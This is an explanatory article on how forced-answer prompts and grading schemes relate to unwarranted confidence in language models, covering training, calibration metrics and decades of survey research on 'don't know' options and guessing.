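# Forced Answers and Unwarranted Confidence in Language Models

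## What are forced answers, and when is confidence unwarranted?

A forced answer is a reply to a prompt whose wording or format doesn't allow "I don't know", "unclear" or a refusal. Examples of such prompts include a multiple-choice test with four options and an instruction to reply with a single word. They are common in work with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Confidence is unwarranted when it exceeds accuracy, as when someone claims to be 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time. Some researchers suspect that language models become overconfident because of forced answers and tests on which "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

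Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and none searched the web. ChatGPT's reply began with a note that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude's reply named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek's named a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for more context.

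If the question also said "answer with a name only", a reply that followed the instruction would have room only for the name. ChatGPT would have to drop its remark about context, and "I don't know" would break the instruction. If it gave the same four-word name, the answer would be just as wrong, but readers would see less sign of a problem. Yet the chatbots gave wrong names even when the prompt didn't force an answer, so the prompt's wording cannot be the whole explanation. Training is the other possible cause to examine.

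### How a model learns to answer

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. For a text made of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ it computes

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the text in the collection becomes more probable. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI lists public internet material, data from third-party partners, and information that users and human trainers provide or generate.

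OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text used for pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns a model could learn. A model whose training data didn't include a person's birthday can still complete "was born on" with a well-formed date, because a date usually follows those words. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on such errors in a simplified setting: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

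A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through post-training, the second phase of training, replies with one sentence naming Bush and another giving the dates of his two terms.

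Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but only on examples of questions followed by good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

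1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Raters are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with the same reward model score, and they prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Raters' choices also reflect habits and tastes that have little to do with quality, such as a bias towards long answers, and the language model can learn these in training.

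Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a program that returns a pass or a fail. The program checks the final answer against a known solution, or checks that the text follows an instruction. The method suits mathematics and computer code. Where no such check exists, developers can have another language model grade each reply against a list of criteria, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "rubrics as rewards".

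### Where graders enter

A grader is whatever scores an answer. It can be an answer key, a rubric, a human rater, a reward model, or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to mark other models' answers. Reward models and automatic checks directly affect the model being trained, because training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers publish their models' results on standard tests called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers consider these scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms, and when deciding which models to deploy. A benchmark that gives zero for both abstentions and errors therefore favours models that guess. Judge models grade answers in benchmarks as well as in training. In SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, a judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

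Developers can use most of these graders on a single model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined a reward model, judge models and automatic checks, including checks on instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". A nine-word reply has little room for a caveat, and a word-count check doesn't measure whether the reader needed one.

### Abstentions, hedges and calibration

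A model abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It hedges when it gives an answer but marks it as uncertain, with words such as "probably" or "I think". A grader can check whether a hedged answer is right, but an abstention contains no claim to check.

Researchers define abstention differently. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it as refusal to answer but treat it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty. They class a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions for a judge model give "I am not sure" as an example of abstention. Under those instructions, "I am not sure, perhaps 1931" could count as an abstention, while a grader that checks only the year would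 mark it correct or incorrect. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for identical replies.

Microsoft AI uses a finer classification for factual questions, in which a judge model labels each reply as one of five types: confident and correct, unconfident and correct, not attempted, unconfident and incorrect, or confident and incorrect. Confident correct answers receive the highest reward, confident errors receive the largest penalty, and abstentions are neutral. The developers reward hedged correct answers less than confident ones to discourage over-hedging.

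Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The usual illustration is a weather forecaster: of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the formal version for a classifier, which says that for every confidence level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

If a model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, about seven should be right. If only four are right, the model is overconfident at that level. Over a whole set of answers, a model is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds the share of answers it gets right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "overconfidence" in this sense.

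Two scores are in common use. The Brier score takes the confidence in each answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the difference and averages the squares. Lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

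ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. The table shows scores for four ways of assigning confidence to those answers, with a separate bin for each confidence level.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Average confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (three right), 60% on the other five (three right) | 75% | 0.285 | 0.15 |
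| 60% on all ten | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% on the six right ones, 10% on the four wrong ones | 58% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100% on all ten | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the answers at 90% contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 to the Brier sum, and those at 60% contribute 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. Dividing the total of 2.85 by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.285. Confidence equals accuracy in the 60% bin but differs from it by 0.30 in the 90% bin, which holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

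The ECE and the Brier score can disagree. If 60% of a model's answers are right, giving every answer 60% confidence brings the ECE to zero but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Giving the right answers 90% and the wrong ones 10% is far more useful and yields a much better Brier score, but a worse ECE. The ECE also depends on the bins. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin a value of exactly 0.70 goes into.

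Calibration error does not measure how often a model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it were always wrong and always reported 0% confidence.

### Four things called "confidence"

Researchers take the confidence figure for these scores from several places, and they use the word "confidence" to mean at least four different things.

*Computed probability* is a number inside the model. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, take the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. For short answers, they give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". Chatbot users do not normally see either number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026)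 lists several other ways to compute confidence, such as the likelihood of the whole answer, with or without an adjustment for length, so one answer can have several computed confidences.

*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is the model's estimate, in its output, of how likely its answer is to be right, such as "80%" or "I am not confident the answer is X". The model generates these words by predicting tokens, like any other text, and they don't necessarily match the computed probability.

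*Tone* is the way something is worded. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) sorts markers of tone into hedged ("might", "possibly", "seems"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") and confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), and randomly assigns a tone to both correct and faulty explanations. Tone overlaps with stated confidence, since "probably" belongs to both, but a flat declarative sentence has a tone without stating any confidence.

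*Inferred confidence*, which Steyvers and colleagues call "human confidence," is a person's estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right, based only on the model's language. In their toy example, the model computes a probability of 0.46 for answer C, and the reader estimates it at 0.95.

The prompt determines what signs of the model's confidence a reader sees. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives three versions of the same request. The first asks for a single succinct sentence, the second also asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 in a separate field, and the third asks the model to hedge the sentence if it is uncertain.

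A forced format can raise inferred confidence without changing the computed probability. Suppose a model computes 0.46 for a name and outputs "I'm not certain, but it may be Alice Moreau", and a program then copies only the name into a spreadsheet. The computed probability is still 0.46, because the model had finished before the program ran. But someone reading the spreadsheet can't distinguish Alice Moreau from other names in the column, some of which the model may have computed at 0.99. If that reader treats every entry as certain and six in ten are right, the result matches the bottom row of the table. A more cautious reader might discount the whole column and so underrate the good entries.

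An instruction in the prompt, such as "Answer with a name only", is a messier case. It removes the caveat, but it also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts, so it may shift the computed probabilities and even change which name the model gives.

### Three effects to tell apart

Whether forced-answer prompts and unforgiving graders cause unwarranted confidence is three separate questions. For example, a model that is free to abstain might answer six of ten factual questions, state 80% confidence in each answer, get five of the six right, and abstain on the other four.

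If such prompts and graders cause more guessing, some of the four abstentions will become answers, most of them probably wrong. A researcher can test this by asking the same questions with and without a "don't know" option and counting right answers, errors and abstentions. A model can guess more without expressing more certainty. If it answers all four questions and says it is "about 10% sure" of each answer, it is guessing, but its confidence may be well calibrated. Survey researchers call the human counterpart a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter.

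Forcing a model to answer may make it express more certainty. In that case, it gives the same answer but moves from "probably" to "definitely", or from 60% to 90%, with no gain in accuracy. The cleanest test compares only the answers that the model gives whether or not it is forced to. Otherwise, extra guesses can be mistaken for increased certainty. Suppose the four extra answers in the example all carry the model's usual 80% confidence and all turn out to be wrong. Accuracy drops from five in six to five in ten, while average stated confidence stays the same. The full set looks much more overconfident, even though the model's confidence in the original six answers has not changed.

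A format that forces a bare answer may only remove the visible sign of doubt. In that case, the probability the model computes for its answer is as low as it would be without the format. A follow-up question or a separate confidence field would reveal the doubt, but someone who reads only the bare answer would not see it. Testing this requires a measure of confidence that the format cannot suppress and a comparison of what readers infer from the bare reply and from the full one. If the format only hides doubt, adding a confidence field might be enough to fix the problem, but it would do little about a tendency toward certainty learned in training.

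A prompt directly affects the reply it asks for, while a grader influences later replies through training and the choice of which model to release. The grader's effects would therefore also appear when a question doesn't force an answer. If scoring contributed to the three wrong expansions of PGGB, it did so through training or model selection.

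## What do people do when a survey offers no "don't know"?

Survey researchers have studied people's forced answers for decades. Much of the debate goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to *Nonattitudes*, a review by Smith (1981), answers given two years apart were only loosely related, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that earlier answers predicted later ones perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict them.

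Converse did not think people had changed their minds. The totals for and against each policy had barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to nearly cancel out changes in the other. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, but if people were really changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people have a real opinion on an issue and never change it, while everyone else has no opinion and picks a side at random at each interview. They may pick one to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called these random answers non-attitudes.

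A third interview can test the model. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 respondents have fixed opinions, evenly divided, and the other 600 flip a coin each time. By the second interview, about 300 of the coin-flippers will have switched sides, and the other 300 will have repeated their first answer by chance. Everyone who switched is a coin-flipper, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. The 700 people who repeated their first answer are 400 with fixed opinions and 300 coin-flippers, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 400/700, or about 0.57.

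Converse ran this test on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted a correlation of 0 for people who had switched sides and 0.47 for people who hadn't. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. Answers to other questions fit the model less closely, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

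These respondents could say that they had no opinion. In the script, which Smith reproduces, interviewers said that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion about everything, and then asked on each issue whether the person had one. If Converse was right, many people without an opinion said that they had one and then guessed. A survey can therefore collect guesses even when it offers "no opinion", and the experiments below measure how many more it collects when it doesn't.

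### Random answers, vague questions or passing thoughts

Converse's critics agreed that the answers were unstable but disagreed about why. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that people have stable attitudes but give different answers on different days because the questions have vague wording and response categories. Achen estimated this measurement error, applied the estimate to the earlier data, and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the error.

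Converse replied that the same team of question writers had produced stable measures of other things, such as party loyalty, and that members of the political elite gave coherent answers to similar policy questions. Smith considers the comparison with elites weak, because Converse had no repeated interviews with American politicians and their questions often differed from the public's. Converse also found that people who had raised an issue unprompted were much more consistent when asked about it. Faulty wording alone does not easily explain this difference, since everyone heard the same questions.

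In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people hold conflicting "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, and the person answers based on those. Zaller and Feldman therefore thought both sides of the debate were wrong to assume that a person has either one settled opinion or none. One man, interviewed at length for a book by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats".

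This theory can also explain why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. If people answer based on what is in mind at the time, the earlier question could change their answers by reminding them about fairness. It would not be expected to sway people who answer at random or already hold a firm view.

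Zaller and Feldman also give figures for ordinary policy questions. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Respondents could again avoid giving an opinion, this time by saying they hadn't thought about it. When the answers were grouped as "cooperate", "middle", "tougher" and "unsure", half of the respondents were in the same group both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Another 13% switched between "cooperate" and "tougher".

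The three theories differ on what a forced answer represents. Converse treats it as noise from someone who has no opinion, while Achen treats it as a real attitude, badly measured. Zaller and Feldman would expect it to reflect whatever the person happened to be thinking about, which may be neither random nor an opinion the person already held.

### Opinions on laws that don't exist

It is hard to know who has an opinion on a real issue, so researchers can instead ask about one they have made up, on which nobody can have an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati did this in a series of experiments about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which never existed. Smith reports that 33% of respondents in a survey of the Cincinnati area took a side on it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between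 26% and 31% offered an opinion.

Most of these opinions disappear when people have an easy way to decline. A no-opinion filter is a preliminary question or response option that lets respondents say they have no view. HuffPost's *Beware* describes one of Bishop's experiments, in which adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" reduced the share with an opinion on the fictional act from 24% to 4%. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that across the American studies, a filter reduced the share from about a third to around one in ten. The correct figure is zero, so some invented opinions remain even with a filter.

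People who answer are often making an educated guess. Some of Schuman and Presser's respondents supported the Monetary Control Act because they opposed inflation and thought the act was a measure against it. The act was really about bank regulation, so their reasoning was sound but started from a wrong guess. Answers to these questions were also correlated with confidence in the government, which wouldn't happen if people were answering at random.

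Sturgis and Smith asked a sample of the British public about a fictional Monetary Control Bill to find out who would offer an opinion on it. People who knew more about politics were less likely to offer one, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to. The effect of interest was larger when interviewers asked about it before asking about the bill. Sturgis and Smith had predicted this, reasoning that people who have just said they are interested in politics will try to answer in order to be consistent.

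A 2013 rerun shows how easily a guess can look like a real opinion. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov asked Americans online about repealing the Public Affairs Act, with "unsure" among the options, and 15% gave an opinion. The pollsters told other respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal it, and 39% of the Republicans among them disagreed, compared with 3% of the Democrats. When the pollsters attributed the position to Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. A reader who saw only those percentages could easily conclude that the parties were divided over the act. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports a British version in which 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it.

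### People who change their answer when the option appears

Similar numbers of people turn to "don't know" on real issues when it is offered. Schuman and Presser randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question, identical except that one explicitly offered "don't know". Smith puts the typical increase in "don't know" answers at 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 4.7% of respondents said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers mentioned "don't know" as an option, 22.4% chose it.

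Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who give an opinion if a question doesn't offer "don't know" but choose "don't know" if it does. Researchers can estimate how many floaters there are from the difference between the two groups. But because each person sees only one version of the question, researchers can't tell whether someone who answers the version without "don't know" is a floater or has a firm opinion.

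Some evidence suggests that many floaters have little to report. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of respondents had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, though a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly thought it was. In an earlier study of adults in Illinois, between 14% and 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question. But such ignorance doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. As Smith points out, a person who opposes all minimum wages on principle can reject an increase without knowing the current rate.

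People also say "don't know" for reasons other than having no opinion. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers recorded 45% of the people who said "don't know" as torn between the options rather than having no view. In a study of American college students, 80% of those who didn't take a side chose the option for mixed feelings over the one for no opinion. Respondents may also use "don't know" to hide an opinion they expect the interviewer to dislike. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that this happens with questions about racial integration, so offering "don't know" can bias the results.

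### The case for leaving the option out

The psychologist Jon Krosnick developed this doubt about "don't know" into a general theory. To answer an attitude question properly, a person has to work out what the question means, search memory for relevant thoughts, combine them into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Krosnick argued that respondents often cut this process short and give the first acceptable response, which he called satisficing. They do this more when the question is difficult, when they find such thinking hard, and when they aren't motivated.

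"Don't know" is an ideal answer for someone who is satisficing, because it is acceptable for any question and takes no thought. If the survey doesn't offer it, the same person may think about the question and report a real opinion. On this theory, offering "don't know" keeps a survey from recording some people's real opinions.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The impact of "no opinion" response options on data quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education were more likely to choose the no-opinion option, as were people who put little effort into answering. Respondents also chose it more often when they answered secretly than aloud, and more often on questions late in the survey.

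Some of these findings support satisficing better than others. People with less education may find the questions more tiring, but they may also have fewer opinions on policy. People who answer secretly may make less effort because they have no interviewer to impress, but they may also be less embarrassed to say honestly that they don't know. The effect of question order is much better evidence. Asking about an issue at the end of an interview presumably doesn't give people fewer opinions about it, but they may well be tired or bored by then.

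Krosnick and colleagues then compared the quality of the answers with and without the option. If leaving it out makes people guess at random, answers from the version without it should be less consistent over time. Suppose that 80 of 100 people have real opinions, and that 10% of them switch sides between interviews. The other 20 have no opinion, so they choose "don't know" if it is offered and flip a coin if it isn't. With the option, 10% of those who answer will switch sides. Without it, ten of the coin-flippers will switch along with the original eight, or 18% of all 100. Krosnick and colleagues found no such loss of consistency. Deliberately changing the question also affected the answers just as much. They concluded that a no-opinion option may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

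The result influenced how pollsters work. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) write in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that many survey organisations follow the advice not to offer "don't know" explicitly. The General Social Survey leaves it out of attitude questions that people fill in themselves, but lets them skip questions.

However, the consistency test detects only random guesses, and the fictional laws show that many guesses aren't random. Someone who supports the Monetary Control Act because it sounds like a measure against inflation will probably make the same mistake at the next interview. Smith expected non-attitudes of this kind to show some consistency over time. Equal consistency with and without a "don't know" option is therefore good evidence that not many people answered at random, but weaker evidence that everyone who answered already had an opinion.

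### An online experiment with 4,810 Americans

Krosnick and colleagues studied interviews conducted around 1990, face to face or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien wanted to know whether the advice still held for online surveys. In late 2022 they recruited 4,810 people from an online panel, matched to the American adult population on age, gender and ethnicity, and asked whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues. A random half could also answer "don't know". The researchers told everyone in advance that they could skip any question.

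Respondents who were not offered "don't know" almost never skipped, leaving 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered (0.05%). Those who were offered it chose it or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). Being allowed to skip was therefore a poor substitute for a visible "don't know". In mainly telephone surveys from an earlier collection, where people could volunteer "don't know" to an interviewer, the median share of "don't know" answers was about 4%.

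The rate varied widely by issue. About 6% of people who could say "don't know" did so on the minimum wage, compared with 20% on capital gains tax cuts and 38.5% on the estate tax, a federal tax on what people leave when they die. Elkjær and Wlezien also measured how much people knew about politics, using five factual questions in the survey. People who got none or one right said "don't know" to 22.5% of the policy questions, compared with 10.7% for people who got four or five right.

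Leaving out "don't know" changed which answer was the most common. On the estate tax, a majority of the group without the option wanted repeal. In the other group, more people chose "don't know" than chose either side. Averaged over the eight issues, 67.3% of everyone asked without the option supported the policies, compared with 58.8% of everyone asked with it.

The balance between supporters and opponents barely changed. Among people who took a side, the "don't know" option moved opinion away from an even split by an average of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The largest shift was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. Satisficing theory predicts little or no change, because people who avoid the effort of answering should have much the same opinions as people who don't. This result seems to support Krosnick.

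But the balance of opinion is a poor way to detect guessing. Suppose that a share *d* of respondents would say "don't know" if they could, and that a share *g* of those people flip a coin when they can't. Everyone else supports the policy at the rate *p*. Then leaving out the option moves measured support towards 50% by

d × g × (p − 0.5).

In this experiment, *d* is 0.15 and *p* is about 0.68 on average. Even if every person who would have said "don't know" flipped a coin, support would fall by only 0.15 × 0.18, or 2.7 points. A small change in the total therefore doesn't rule out a lot of guessing.

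Elkjær and Wlezien used a similar calculation to estimate how many people guessed. They assumed that people who would have chosen "don't know" either guess at random or have real opinions, and that those with real opinions divide in the same way as people who answered when the option was available. On these assumptions, 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" guessed when the option was missing, and the other 63% had an opinion they would have used "don't know" to avoid reporting. Among people with little political information, 73% guessed, compared with 4% among the best informed. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If people guess from clues in the wording, as they do with fictional laws, their answers may not split evenly, and the calculation can wrongly count them as having opinions.

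The difference between informed and uninformed people also appears in the answers themselves. For people with little political information, "don't know" moved measured support away from an even split on these five issues:

| Issue | Shift among people with little political information | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
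| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a shift at least that large if the option made no difference. For the best-informed people, the shifts on these issues were close to zero. On the estate tax, uninformed respondents split almost evenly between keeping and eliminating the tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it.

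The pattern is consistent with uninformed people guessing, but the evidence is uneven. Only 18% of the sample were in this group, and on the other three issues (capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates) offering "don't know" didn't move their answers in the predicted direction. On abortion and the infrastructure bill, where it did, it also changed whether informed or uninformed people appeared more supportive.

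### How sure were the people who had to answer?

After each policy question, Elkjær and Wlezien also asked everyone who had taken a side how sure they were, from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". People who had been offered a "don't know" option were surer of their answers than those who hadn't, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was only 0.07 on the minimum wage but 0.6 on the estate tax.

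Selection is a simpler explanation for this result than the "don't know" option making people more confident. Elkjær and Wlezien assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups as a whole were comparable, but they asked about confidence only when someone had taken a side. In one group, many unsure people had said "don't know" and so weren't asked. In the other group, unsure people were still included and lowered the average. The option can therefore raise average confidence without making any individual surer.

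The estate tax figures show that selection could account for the whole difference. If the four answers score from 1 to 4, average confidence was 3.0 without "don't know" and 3.39 with it. Suppose that the option changed nobody's confidence and only removed the 38.5% who used it. For the averages to come out as they did, those people must have had an average confidence of

(3.0 − 0.615 × 3.39) / 0.385 ≈ 2.4,

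which is between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". That is a believable figure for people who would rather have said "don't know".

The forced group therefore contained more doubt, which people reported when asked. A dataset that records only "support" or "oppose" omits that doubt. Of the three effects that forced answers might have, this experiment provides evidence of more guessing and of doubt that the format hides, but none that forcing people to answer makes them surer. The confidence of people who would take a side with or without a "don't know" option would settle that question, but those people are hard to identify in the forced group.

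The follow-up question probably didn't uncover all of the doubt. Elkjær and Wlezien report a baseline of 79% of people who were fairly or extremely sure of their answer on the estate tax. If that was the level without "don't know", only 21% said they were unsure, although 38.5% chose "don't know" when they could. Nearly half of the people who would have chosen "don't know" must then have said they were at least fairly sure. Some of them may have had real opinions and would have chosen it only to save effort, as Krosnick would expect. Others may have guessed and then overstated how sure they were. The survey data don't distinguish between the two groups.

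At least one respondent objected to the format. Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of the questions later in the survey and switched the versions, so people who had been able to say "don't know" no longer could. One person who had said "don't know" about the estate tax then had to choose between keeping and eliminating it. In a message to the researchers, this person reported still having no idea and asked them to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

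## Do people who say "don't know" to a factual question know the answer?

There is no right answer to whether the United States should keep its estate tax, so Elkjær and Wlezien could only estimate how many people had guessed. Factual questions are closer to the tests that language models take, because researchers can mark the answers. Suppose an interviewer asks which party has the most seats in the House of Representatives, then presses everyone who says "don't know" for an answer. People who have no idea should be right about as often as a random pick, so if the group does better than that, some of them knew something.

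Political scientists disagree about whether they do. Surveys usually measure political knowledge by counting correct answers, so "don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Jeffery Mondak criticised this measure in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2000), and argued with colleagues in a series of articles that it partly reflects how willing people are to guess. If two people each know the answers to six of ten true-or-false questions, the one who says "don't know" to the other four scores six, while the one who guesses scores about eight. Mondak therefore recommended multiple-choice questions that don't offer "don't know".

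### Pressing people for an answer

Mondak ran experiments in two surveys, a 1998 pilot for the American National Election Studies and a survey based in Tallahassee (described in Boudreau and Lupia 2011, *Political Knowledge*). Interviewers asked some respondents questions that began "Do you happen to know" and accepted "don't know" as an answer. They asked others the same questions but requested their best guess even if they weren't sure, and this group said "don't know" less often. In the 1998 pilot, interviewers also recorded each "don't know" and then pressed for an answer. Mondak and Davis (2001) found that these later answers were right significantly more often than blind guesses would be.

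Miller and Orr (2008) removed the "don't know" option altogether. They gave 965 undergraduates eight online questions, each with three possible answers. Students got 61% right and 21% wrong when the questions encouraged "don't know", and 70% right and 29% wrong when it wasn't available. Blind guessing among three options should add about two wrong answers for every right one, but right answers rose slightly more than wrong ones.

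The standard correction for guessing turns such a result into an estimate of how many people knew the answer. Suppose a question has k options, a share s of the people who answer know the right one, and everyone else picks at random. The share of right answers is then

p = s + (1 − s)/k,

and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

In Miller and Orr's experiment, removing "don't know" added nine points of right answers and eight of wrong ones, so about 53% of the extra answers were right. With three options, the correction gives

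(0.53 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.29.

By this estimate, about three in ten of the "don't know" responses came from students who knew the answer. But the formula assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea. If these students all ruled out one wrong option and guessed between the other two, half of their answers would be right. The formula would then give an estimate that a quarter of them knew the answer, although none did.

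Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked 1,006 people in a British telephone survey whether each of three statements was true or false. When interviewers told people to say so if they didn't know, 33% of responses were "don't know", compared with 9% when interviewers asked for a best guess. A third group could answer "probably true" or "probably false" as well as "definitely", and 23% of their responses were "don't know". Some people apparently say "don't know" because the only other option is to sound certain.

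Interviewers then asked the people in the first and third groups who had said "don't know" for their best guess. On two of the statements, these guesses were right no more often than chance. On the third, two-thirds were right, which implies, after correcting for lucky guesses, that one person in three knew the answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith concluded that "don't know" answers conceal little knowledge. Boudreau and Lupia object that three true-or-false statements are too few to settle the question. Miller and Orr suggested that offering three answers may prompt people to use partial knowledge in a way that true-or-false questions don't.

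The British test could also have missed a modest amount of knowledge. If the three groups were equal in size, at most about 190 people per statement gave a best guess after saying "don't know". Chance could easily move their score seven points above or below 50%, so the test might not have distinguished a score of 57% from guessing, even though that score would mean that one in seven knew the answer.

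Luskin and Bullock (2011) compared ways of wording "don't know" in two national survey experiments. Discouraging "don't know" slightly raised the number of right answers on open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. Luskin and Bullock considered the gain on multiple-choice questions spurious. What People Know's *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their conclusion that anyone hoping to find "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports that people whom Luskin and Bullock discouraged from saying "don't know" got 60.7% of answers right, or 47.1% after correcting for guessing.

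Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment on three online platforms. On two of them, they also found no hidden knowledge. On the third, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, respondents did say "don't know" to questions they could answer. Brown and Pope think these workers have learned to avoid errors because the site's tasks often include attention checks and other quality controls. If so, being penalised for mistakes can teach people to abstain even when they know the answer.

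The two sides' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both indicate that most people who know an answer give it even when they can say "don't know". *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research by Luskin and Bullock, Sturgis and others as evidence that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still choose "don't know". A comparable figure for Miller and Orr's students is about 9%. Guessing among three options should produce one right answer for every two wrong ones, so subtracting half the percentage wrong from the percentage right estimates how much the students knew. That was about 50.5% of the answers (61 − 21/2) when the questions encouraged "don't know" and 55.5% (70 − 29/2) when they had to answer. The five-point difference is 9% of 55.5.

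Who says "don't know" may matter more than how many people do. Mondak and Anderson (2004) found that women said it more often than men even when interviewers encouraged guessing, and that discouraging "don't know" cut men's lead in right answers by about half. Other researchers dispute that the tendency to say "don't know" varies from person to person. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Jessee (2017) in which personality differences didn't matter, and Shen and colleagues list studies on both sides.

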